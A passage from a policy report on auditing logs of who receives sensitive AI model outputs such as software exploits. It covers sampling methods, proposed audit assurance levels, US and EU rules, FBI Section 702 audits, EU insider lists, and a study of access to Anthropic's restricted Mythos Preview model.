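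Suppose an auditor visits the developer in the hospital case in January to check the previous year's log, which has 400 entries. The audit could go like this:

1. Define the population. The auditor and the developer agree on what counts as a disclosure, over what period, and which staff and contractors the audit covers.
2. Confirm entries against evidence. The auditor draws a sample from the log and asks for the documents behind each entry. For entry 214, these are the email to Osei, Brandt's approval and Osei's signed receipt.
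3. Look for disclosures with no entry. The auditor draws a second sample from another source, such as outgoing mail, and looks for each disclosure in the log.
4. Interview recipients. The auditor asks Osei what he received, when, and who else has it.
5. Test the controls. The auditor tries to open an account on the restricted model, or send out a file marked as an exploit, without creating a log entry.
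6. Report. The auditor writes down what the audit covered, what errors it found and what the developer would not show.
7. Follow up. Some months later, the auditor repeats the tests that the developer failed.

The first step largely determines what the auditor can find in the other six. For example, if the developer defines disclosures as reports sent by its security researchers, the auditor will miss an exploit that a sales engineer showed a customer during a demonstration.

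The interviews can produce evidence that the developer does not have. If Osei says that he forwarded the report to a contractor, the auditor has found a breach of the rule on onward sharing, even though entry 214 is accurate. The auditor should choose whom to interview, because the developer would probably choose the recipients who followed the rules most carefully.

The auditor can do most of the audit without opening an exploit. Anyone who opens one becomes another recipient and needs a log entry too. Comparing hashes is usually enough to confirm that the file sent is the one recorded in the log.

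### Why checking the log cannot reveal a missing entry

Suppose the developer made 404 disclosures last year and logged 400 of them. An auditor could check all 400 entries and still know nothing about the other four. The auditor therefore has to work in the other direction, from a disclosure to its entry. Several sources can supply the disclosures:

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
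|---|---|---|
| Outgoing mail | Reports sent from work accounts | Messages from a private phone |
| Network records | Large uploads to outside sites | A photograph of a screen |
| Invoices and account lists | Customers who have access but no entry | Free accounts and shared logins |
| The secure file store | Staff who opened an exploit for no recorded reason | Copies they made earlier |
| Recipients' files | Reports that known recipients received | Recipients whom nobody has named |

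These sources are useful only if the people who keep the log cannot edit them. If the security team both writes the log and exports its own mail for the auditor, it can leave the same message out of both. The auditor should extract the mail directly, or watch someone from another department do it.

The developer's own monitoring has a similar weakness. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models while they run and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But he concluded that this holds only if the organisation running the model cooperates, and that none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

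### How many disclosures to check

Suppose 1% of the developer's disclosures are missing from the log, and the auditor picks 300 disclosures at random from a source that contains all of them. Each has a 99% chance of being in the log, so the chance that all 300 are in it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry.

If a share *p* of disclosures is missing and the auditor checks *n* disclosures, the chance of catching at least one missing disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

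| Share of disclosures missing from the log | Chance that a sample of 300 catches one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

If the auditor checks 300 disclosures and finds none missing from the log, then probably fewer than 1% of all disclosures are missing. Anthropic's log would need roughly 11,000 entries, so up to 110 disclosures could still be unlogged. An auditor can use a sample to show that a developer usually logs its disclosures, but sampling is a poor way to find the one email that caused a leak.

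The formula assumes a large number of disclosures. If there are only 404 and four are missing, a sample of 300 has a 99.6% chance of including at least one of the missing ones, but the auditor might as well check all 404.

The 300 sampled items also have to be disclosures. If only one outgoing email in a thousand contains a sensitive output, 300 random emails will usually contain none. The auditor first has to narrow down the mail, for instance by searching for attachments whose hashes match files in the secure store, or for messages from researchers to outside addresses. Any such search will miss some disclosures, such as an exploit in an encrypted archive, and the sample's results don't apply to those.

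### When the second source is incomplete too

People who avoid the log may also avoid work email. Suppose the developer made 10,000 disclosures, of which 100 are unlogged, and every logged disclosure appears in the mail archive. The auditor's chances then depend on how many of the unlogged ones appear there too:

| Unlogged disclosures in the mail archive | Chance that a sample of 300 catches one |
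|---|---|
| All 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 20 | 45% |
| None | 0% |

In the last row, an auditor would find a perfect match between the log and the archive no matter how many messages they checked. If the auditor reported with 95% confidence that 99% of disclosures were in the log, that finding would apply only to disclosures made by work email.

The same problem affects estimates of the total number of disclosures. Suppose the auditor finds 500 disclosures in recipients' files and 490 of them are in the log. The auditor can infer that the log contains 98% of all disclosures only if unlogged disclosures were as likely as logged ones to turn up in those files. The true figure could be lower, because people like the researcher's friend in the hospital case would never have handed over their files.

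Using several sources helps if they fail for different reasons. A researcher who sends an exploit from a private phone leaves nothing in the mail archive, but the secure store may show that they opened the file at midnight. The auditor can then interview the researcher, although opening the file does not prove a disclosure.

### Planted disclosures and surprise visits

An auditor can also test the log with disclosures they arrange themselves. With a senior manager's agreement, the auditor asks an employee to send a harmless imitation of an exploit to a test address, through the usual channels and without warning the people who keep the log. A few days later, the auditor checks whether the log has an entry for it. The employee should not know that the test is about logging, because they would then be careful to log the disclosure.

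A few planted disclosures are weak evidence that a log is complete. If staff forget to log one disclosure in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten planted disclosures will all be logged. The auditor would need to plant 29 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. Planted disclosures also detect forgetfulness better than dishonesty, because an employee who secretly sends an exploit to a friend may still log every official disclosure.

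Surprise visits make it harder for a developer to prepare for an audit. A developer that knows the date in advance can fill gaps in its log and, unless outside witnesses sign the log, backdate the new entries. On a surprise visit, the auditor can ask for the previous day's outgoing mail and log entries before the developer has had time to make them match.

### A proposal for auditing AI developers

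*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan so far for outside audits of leading AI companies. Under this plan, auditors would use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims, and would state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for this purpose. Because the plan covers safety and security in general, the third and fourth columns below apply it to a dissemination log.

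| Level | Time and rough cost | What an auditor might do with the log | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Read the logging policy and check some entries | Anything the developer leaves out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Interview staff and compare the log with samples of mail and invoices | Deliberate concealment, and teams outside the sample |
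| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Compare the log continuously with mail, accounts and file access | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Add surprise inspections, several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers | Ways of evading checks that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

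The first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. An auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor could discover that researchers often forget to log reports sent to open-source maintainers, but would probably not discover that an executive had quietly given a friendly company access to a restricted model.

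For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues propose detecting whether a company has withheld information through methods such as sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting and paying employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. An audit of recipient records needs some of these methods from the start, because its main purpose is to find what the developer left out. Comparing a log with a mail archive is also much easier than AAL-4's checks on computer hardware, so there is little reason to postpone it until the higher levels are feasible.

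Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors can reach a correct conclusion about the wrong thing. One example is "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. An audit of only Glasswing's partners could have missed the contractor through which outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

Audit findings also go out of date. Under the proposal, auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on and withdraw the finding when those conditions change. For example, an audit of who had access to Mythos in September 2026 would have provided little information about the users who joined after Anthropic opened applications in October.

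#### Access and independence

A developer has good reasons not to give an outside firm its mail archive and a list of unpatched flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the files could influence. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices on devices that the developer monitors. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests, or it would learn which messages the auditor had picked.

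The auditor's independence matters as much as access. Under the proposal, the lead auditor holds no shares in the company, and auditing firms keep audits separate from consulting. People who move between a developer and an auditor first wait out a cooling-off period. Payment cannot depend on the result, and Brundage and colleagues would go further and reduce auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit.

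The company may correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditor decides what it concludes. The final report states the audit's scope, its level of assurance and the reasons for each conclusion. For a dissemination log, the scope should name each source the auditor compared with the log and each one the developer refused to provide. If the auditor never saw any mail, for example, a finding of no missing entries doesn't show that the log includes outputs sent by mail.

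### What current laws and pledges require

As of late 2026, several laws and promises address outside checks on AI developers, but none expressly requires a developer to record who receives its sensitive outputs.

| Instrument | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yearly audit of the largest developers |
| California SB 813 | Law | Voluntary assessment by approved organisations |
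| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by 2029 | Rules for auditors, not a duty to hire one |
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Regulators can request documents and test models |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | Permanent access for outsiders |

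#### Illinois and California

Illinois comes closest to requiring a useful audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement the Illinois law's biggest departure from California's and New York's frontier AI laws. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

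The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. An auditor then checks whether the developer has complied and assesses its internal controls. These details come from the engrossed version of the bill, which preceded the final Act, but DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the audit in the enacted law covers the section on these frameworks.

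The framework has to cover the security of unreleased model weights, but the bill does not mention a list of people who have received an exploit. If the developer committed in its framework to keeping such a list, the auditor would still have to examine it, because the developer must comply with what it writes there. A developer could therefore get a credible audit of its dissemination log by adding a sentence to its framework, or avoid one by leaving that sentence out.

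The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers some sensitive outputs better than others. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, so a framework could naturally include records of who received a pathogen design. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used the heart-monitor exploit from the forum, the attack would probably fall outside the definition.

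Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies. These limits are tolerable for an audit of recipients, since an auditor in the developer's office can compare a mail archive with a log and leave with only the totals. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

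California has chosen to regulate auditors without making developers hire them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of a law completed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, and these must consider the organizations' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. It explicitly states that no developer has to use one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers still have some reason to get an audit, because one done under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence if somebody later sues over harm caused by an AI system, though it does not settle the case.

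The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits it covers. A registered auditor may not seek a job with the company during an audit, and the public can report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it might not cover a voluntary audit of a dissemination log, because no California law requires the log.

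#### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Ansari points out that this threshold concerns training and attaches no duty to individual uses of the model. A developer could therefore comply without being able to identify who had obtained an exploit from its model.

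The Act's rules for automatic logs apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These logs record how a system is used, not who receives its outputs.

The code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, mainly to test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It also suggests releasing a model in stages, for example to vetted users first. A developer that did this would need a list of those users, but the code does not call for recording each disclosure or auditing the list.

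#### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

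Under the accord, an outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These controls concern a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into other systems, and do not expressly cover who has access to the model. A company could have the auditor check access too, since the accord sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the accord is not a law and creates no common auditor, so nobody could force a company to do so.

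Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies could be more useful for finding unlogged disclosures. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator who works in the building and reads internal messages might notice an employee offering an exploit to a customer, which no sample of log entries would reveal. Having an evaluator there all year also makes it harder for the company to hide problems before an inspection.

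The pledges do not give evaluators a specific duty to check who receives sensitive outputs. Evaluators' access would cover only the developer's own systems, so they would need separate permission to see the agency's files. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more broadly that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask questions, issue warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. For recipient records, the power to publish may be enough in most cases. But if a developer keeps handing out exploits without logging them, an evaluator also needs a contact who can suspend the disclosures.

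### Do audits change conduct?

The FBI offers a rare case in which outsiders repeatedly checked how staff used sensitive data and the government published yearly counts. Under Section 702, the surveillance power behind many of the NSA reports discussed earlier, the government collects foreigners' communications, including their exchanges with Americans. FBI staff can search the results for a particular US person. ODNI's yearly transparency reports give these totals:

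| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for US persons |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

Audits helped expose the problem. Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples of searches and found many that broke the rules, including one that covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They reported violations to the court that oversees the programme, and the court's opinions pressured the FBI to change.

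The FBI then changed its software and its rules. In the summer of 2021, it stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so users had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for searches covering 100 or more terms at once, and later required staff to give a written reason before reading the results of a search for a US person. In April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly all searches for US persons in advance, and told the Justice Department to audit every search for a US person within 180 days.

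Compliance seems to have improved along with the totals. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of sampled searches followed the rules before the 2021 changes and 96% did afterwards. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI was no longer making improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier.

Audits don't explain the whole fall. About 1.9 million of the searches in the first row came from an investigation of foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked for possible victims. Without them, the total would still have fallen from about 1.1 million to 119,383, but the new default took effect at around the same time and would have stopped accidental searches even without audits. The largest later fall, of about 90%, came in the year when Congress tightened the rules on approval. Some agents may also have given up on legitimate searches because the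 paperwork took too long.

The totals may also omit some searches. The Justice Department found that a filter in an FBI system let staff pick out a particular person's communications without the system treating this as a search. Staff who used the filter did not have to follow the rules for searches, and the yearly counts did not include their use of it. Auditors who sampled only recorded searches could not have found these cases.

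An audit might show that researchers at an AI developer often email exploits without logging them. The developer could then change its mail system to hold any message with an exploit attached until the sender completes a log entry. This change would probably do more than a second audit to make researchers log their emails, but a second audit would still need to check whether they had started sending exploits some other way.

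## What changes when the discloser is a company?

Congress could tighten the rules on FBI searches because a law already governed them. No law expressly requires an AI developer to log who receives its sensitive outputs, so it keeps a log only if it wants to or has promised someone it will. It also chooses its recipients, many of whom pay it. But a developer can do some things that agencies can't, such as close an account anywhere in the world within minutes. The closest precedent for making companies record who knows a dangerous secret comes from securities law.

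### An agency and a developer side by side

The table compares how the company that found the heart-monitor flaw would typically handle its records with how a government laboratory would if it had found the flaw instead. It uses American rules for the laboratory.

| Question | Public agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it keep a log? | A statute or regulation requires one | Its own policy or a contract |
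| Who can demand the log? | Congress, inspectors general, courts and sometimes the person concerned | Courts, investigators with subpoena powers, and customers if their contracts allow it |
| Who chooses the recipients? | The law limits who is eligible, and officials decide each case | The developer, within export controls and sanctions |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | Usually another public body, with public money | Usually the developer |
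| What if the log is missing or false? | Discipline, loss of access to shared databases, sometimes prosecution | Lost customers, or a lawsuit if the developer broke a contract or misled the public |
| What can the public see? | Published counts, and documents released on request | Whatever the developer publishes |
| What if the organisation closes? | Another body normally takes over the records | A buyer may get the log, or nobody may keep it |

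A hospital that suffered a break-in could sue the developer and ask a court for the log, but only if it learned that the developer had found the flaw. The vendor has no general right to learn who else received a report about its own product. A congressional committee could demand the log, but probably only after the leak had become a scandal.

Companies often fail or change hands, whereas agencies rarely close. Suppose the developer runs out of money in June, while some hospitals are still waiting for a patch. The administrator who takes over has to raise money for creditors and has a reason to delete the usage log, because storing it costs money every month. The researchers who know what report HM-31 contained have left. Osei promised the developer he would delete the exploit by 1 July, but nobody there will check whether he did.

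A sale can be worse, because the buyer gets the exploits and the names of everyone who has them, and the buyer might be a competitor of the vendor or a company that sells exploits. The developer could prepare by regularly depositing an encrypted copy of its log with an outside body, which would get the key if the developer closed. The log is small, so this would cost very little. The developer's agreements with recipients could also let the same body enforce the recipients' promises.

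### Recipients the developer depends on

Unlike a police force sharing files with other forces, an AI developer may have a commercial interest in who asks for its outputs. The requester may be a customer, an investor, a supplier or a rival, and sometimes one company is all of these. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and makes the rival Gemini models. It was also a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

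Google maintains a browser and an operating system that billions of people use, so it belonged on any sensible list of defenders. But there were also commercial reasons to include it, and an outsider cannot tell how much these counted compared with the security reasons. Records of refusals would reveal more. The rules on unmasking require intelligence agencies to record the requests they deny, and a developer should do the same. An auditor could then check whether the developer had turned down a company that differed from its approved customers only in how much it spent.

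Suppliers are hard to discipline. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Any developer would hesitate to cut off its server provider for failing to log who received an exploit, though there is no sign that Anthropic has been lenient with a supplier.

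A strict log can also reduce sales. Suppose two developers offer similar models, but one asks customers to name every engineer and outsider who receives an exploit. A bank's security chief might well choose the other. A salesperson on commission also has a reason to let a large customer skip the form. Staff whose pay does not depend on sales should therefore approve and log the developer's disclosures.

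A developer that finds a flaw in a competitor's product has to report it to a company it is trying to beat, and it may also be tempted to warn its own customers first. The times in a dissemination log would show whether it did, so an auditor has good reason to read them. That scrutiny gives developers a reason to dislike the log.

### Paying the auditor

Brundage and colleagues would forbid paying an auditor based on the audit's result, but the auditor would still want next year's contract. Only a handful of developers need audits of this kind, and the most thorough audits cost several million dollars a year. Losing one client could ruin a small auditing firm, and the other developers would know why it had lost the work.

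Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether the outside checker is independent by a stricter test, neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it, even when working in its building. An audit that the developer pays for directly would fail this test. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer, choose the auditors and appoint them for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short. This would remove the auditor's main reason to please the developer, but it would not make the auditor competent, and a regulator under pressure to save money might pick the cheapest.

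Some auditors also need the product. Security companies have the skills to audit a log of exploits, but several are recipients themselves. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, were launch partners in Glasswing. A firm that relied on Mythos for its other work would be auditing a company that could cut off its access. Auditors should at least publish which restricted models they use, and preferably should not audit the log of a model they depend on.

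Public auditors have conflicts of interest too. An inspector general belongs to the same government as the agency under review, and a president can dismiss one, but inspectors general don't lose revenue when they find a missing entry.

### The government as recipient and overseer

In the hospital case, the government agency received the exploit and its contractor leaked it. Government evaluators can receive more than ordinary customers do. When the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared a Chinese open-weight model with leading closed ones in July 2026, they ran the American closed models with system-level safeguards turned off, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it also gives officials a restricted capability, which a complete dissemination log would include.

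The same governments would naturally oversee such a log, but their intelligence agencies might also want working exploits for their own operations. If an agency received an exploit for hospital software before the vendor did, an accurate log would show that and how much earlier the agency had it. The agency would probably prefer to keep the entry out of the log. A developer that depends on the government's permission to sell its models would find it hard to refuse such a request, particularly after the June order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers.

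Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that classification should cover a record's content but never its existence. A developer could then publish that it had made, say, 40 disclosures to governments, while keeping the agencies' names secret. The body that checks those entries should not be one that receives exploits. It could report yearly totals to the legislature, as intelligence agencies do for unmasking. The checker would still not be fully separate from the agencies that receive exploits, because the same government might appoint it and set its budget.

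### What a developer can do that an agency cannot

A developer that gives a customer access to its model can see each request as it arrives, unless the contract prevents it from reading the text. It can notice a login from an unfamiliar country and close the account within two hours. A police force, by contrast, usually cannot see what happens to a file after sending it to another force.

A developer can also bind recipients abroad by contract. A hospital in Japan has no duties under an American police regulation, but it will sign the developer's contract to get the model. The contract can require the hospital to keep a log, name its users and accept an audit. A developer can change these terms far faster than a legislature can change a law. Enforcing the terms is harder, since suing a foreign ministry is slow and may be impossible.

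The developer can see only so much on its servers. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, points out that a provider knows its model best but may not know a customer's legal duties, contracts or chain of approval. Wang works for the company Ond Holdings and favours giving customers the final say over what AI systems do in their business, but the point still holds for tracing. The developer can see that account 417 obtained an exploit, but only the vendor knows whether the engineer was supposed to ask for one.

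A developer's power to revoke access also needs limits. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A developer that closes an account over a missing log entry should give the customer the reason and a quick appeal, because otherwise customers will learn to hide mistakes.

### Lists of people who know a secret

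A company planning a takeover has to tell lawyers, bankers and accountants, any of whom could profit from the news before it becomes public. EU law calls such news *inside information*, which roughly means unpublished information that would significantly move a share price. Article 18 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires a listed company to keep an *insider list* of everyone who has access to such information while working for it.

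For each person, the list must give:

- who they are
- why they are on the list
- the date and time they got access

The list must also show when the company drew it up. The company must update it promptly when somebody gains or loses access, or when the reason for including them changes. It must keep each version for at least five years and give the list to the regulator as soon as possible after a request. It must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that each person on the list acknowledges their duties in writing and knows the penalties for misusing the information.

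Companies usually keep a separate section of their insider list for each deal or event, so the law does not require them to record what each person learned. A permanent section can cover the few people who have access to all inside information at all times. An AI developer could do the same, with one section for each exploit and a permanent one for the security staff who can access every exploit.

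Outside advisers raise the same problem as the agency's contractor in the hospital case. ESMA's *Final Report on the draft implementing technical standards* (2025) explains how the EU's securities regulator would handle it. The company names one contact at each outside firm, because it may not know how the information circulates there. The firm must keep its own list, and a regulator can request both lists to identify everyone who had access. Under a similar rule for exploits, the developer would have listed Osei, the agency would have listed its analysts and a contact at the contractor, and the contractor would have listed its employee, so an investigator could have reached that employee with three requests.

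The EU recently simplified insider lists. ESMA's draft dropped people's home addresses, personal phone numbers and surnames at birth, and required a date of birth only for people without a national identification number. The final templates are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026) and follow ESMA's draft, according to Eubelius' *EU Listing Act update*. Companies have had to use them since 5 July 2026 (Arthur Cox, *EU MAR reforms new insider list format applies from 5 July 2026*, 2026).

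It is hard to tell how much the lists help to catch anyone, because ESMA's report doesn't give the number of cases in which a list led investigators to a culprit. Most of the 19 organisations that answered its consultation found the permanent section useful, partly because it helps regulators to investigate quickly. A few wanted to abolish the lists, saying that regulators have other ways to detect abuse. One warned that recording fewer names and details would weaken deterrence. The respondents included listed companies, trading venues and trade associations, so many had more experience of writing the lists than of using them in an investigation.

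A regulator can also find people missing from an insider list through their trades. Trading venues and brokers must report suspicious orders. If somebody who is not on the list buys many shares the day before a takeover, the regulator can ask who told them. Attacks can help trace an exploit in the same way, but less reliably, because attackers hide their identities and may have found the flaw themselves.

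Under the EU regulation published on EUR-Lex, securities regulators can question anyone, inspect business premises and, under certain conditions, obtain phone records. A person who gives a regulator information under the regulation does not breach a contract's confidentiality terms. Any law on AI disclosures would need the same rule, because otherwise a recipient who had signed a confidentiality agreement might not report a leak.

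These lists would not cover most sensitive AI outputs today. If the vendor's shares are listed in the EU and the heart-monitor flaw is serious enough to move their price, the vendor would have to record which of its own staff know about the flaw. The developer would not have to do the same for its staff, because it does not work for the vendor.

### Records of approaches to investors

A company that wants to sell new shares may first ask a few large investors, in confidence, whether they would buy. Article 11 of the same regulation sets rules for these approaches, called *market soundings*. They correspond quite closely to the steps a developer might take before it sent the hospital exploit to the agency:

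| Step in a market sounding | Compulsory? | Equivalent for the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the conversation will include inside information, and write down why | Yes | Record whether the agency needs the working exploit |
| Get the recipient's consent before telling them | Optional | Ask Osei whether the agency wants it |
| Tell them that they may not trade on it and must keep it confidential | Optional | Tell him what he may do with it and who may see it |
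| Record what they learned, when, and which firm and people received it | Optional | Write entry 214 |
| Tell them when the information stops being inside information | Yes, unless it is already public | Tell him when a patch comes out |

The company keeps the records for at least five years and shows them to the regulator on request. If it follows all the optional steps, the law treats it as having disclosed the information in the normal course of its work, which is lawful. These steps became optional under a package of reforms called the Listing Act. Most of the package's changes to the Market Abuse Regulation took effect on 4 December 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *Listing Act changes to EU Market Abuse Regulation* (2024).

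This would be a good model for a law on AI outputs. If an exploit leaked and a hospital sued, a court could presume that the developer had handled the disclosure carefully, provided the developer had made a complete record at the time. The presumption should cover how the developer sent the exploit, but not whether it chose a sensible recipient. Otherwise a developer could give an exploit to a criminal and protect itself by keeping a complete record.

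Asking for consent first also helps recipients who can't store an exploit securely. An open-source maintainer in that position could decline the exploit and ask for a description of the flaw instead.

The United States has a different rule for selective disclosure, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"). If a listed company tells an analyst, or a shareholder who is likely to trade, something important that the public does not know, it must also tell the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. The company can avoid this duty by having the recipient agree to keep the information confidential. Article 17(8) of the EU regulation, in the text in force from December 2024, contains a similar duty and exception.

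Regulation FD helps little with tracing because it does not require a list of recipients. It also applies only to companies that file public reports under securities law, which excludes privately held developers. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The rule would then cover news that could move Anthropic's share price, but few exploits for other companies' software would do that. The rule's remedy, public disclosure, would also be dangerous because it would give everyone an exploit that only one person had received.

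### What one company's choice of recipients changed

Anthropic's decisions about who received Mythos Preview had measurable effects. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used public records of software flaws from October 2025 to September 2026 to compare 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms throughout, so he could be confident that none had joined the programme.

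Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China. He ended that comparison in May because some of the 26 may have received access when Glasswing expanded in June. For the shares of flaws that attackers exploited, the comparison starts in January 2024.

| Change at the 13 firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with the 26 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
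| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, not statistically significant | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |

In the comparison with Chinese firms, the first row amounts to about 36 more flaws a month for each firm. Flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%. The figure in the other column is smaller partly because most of the increase came after May. Mosk also tested a pretend launch in April 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the firms' flaw counts were already rising faster for some other reason.

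The firms' own teams account for about a third of the extra disclosures. Before it got access, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. Reports from outside researchers also rose, roughly tripling, although they did not have Mythos Preview, so access to the model cannot directly explain the whole increase. Some outsiders may have been using public AI tools to search the best-known American products.

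The share of flaws exploited within three months fell only because more flaws were disclosed. The number exploited in that time stayed at about 6.5 a month across the 13 firms. Mosk calls the decline in the share suggestive and finds no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. His data can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had reported flaws in 2024. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop working. Some of this shift may have started before the launch, since their reports on the 13 firms' code seem to have been declining during 2025. If the rest was due to Glasswing, Anthropic's choice also affected the security of companies that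 never had the model.

The study has other limits. Anthropic did not choose the partners at random, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk counted the flaws that firms published, not all those they found. A published fix also protects only the users who install it.

He could do the study only because he knew which firms had access. Anthropic did not name the more than 40 other organisations that joined at the launch or the roughly 150 that it added in June, so outsiders cannot measure how access affected them. Some of the 26 comparison firms may have been among the unnamed launch organisations, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

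The dates when partners gained access were also uncertain. Anthropic said at the launch that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Mosk had to treat March as a month of partial access. A dissemination log would have shown him every organisation with access and its starting date. Anthropic would not have to publish the log, since approved researchers could analyse it on a regulator's premises.

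### Who should hold the list of recipients?

The simplest option is voluntary publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend it as a first step for records of important decisions, because one company can start without waiting for the others. Under their proposal, the company would give the full record to a supervisor and a summary to the public, and would say why and for how long it was withholding anything. Anthropic could publish the number of Glasswing members by country and sector and say when it expected to name them. It could do this within a week, but it could also stop at any time.

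A contract is harder to abandon. A large bank or a government department could refuse to buy access unless the developer kept a log and let an auditor read it. Smaller customers have little power to change a developer's standard terms. Contracts also leave out the people most at risk. For example, the hospitals that ran the heart-monitor program had no agreement with the developer.

The third option is a confidential register. A regulator could collect every entry in a central database, as one respondent suggested to ESMA for insider lists. This would make searches fast, but anyone who broke in could learn who held every unpatched exploit in the country. The regulator could instead leave the log with the developer and demand it when necessary, as regulators do with insider lists, but the developer could alter the log before handing it over.

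A combination would avoid most of these problems. The developer would keep the log but send the regulator a hash of it every day, so the regulator could detect later changes without holding anything worth stealing.

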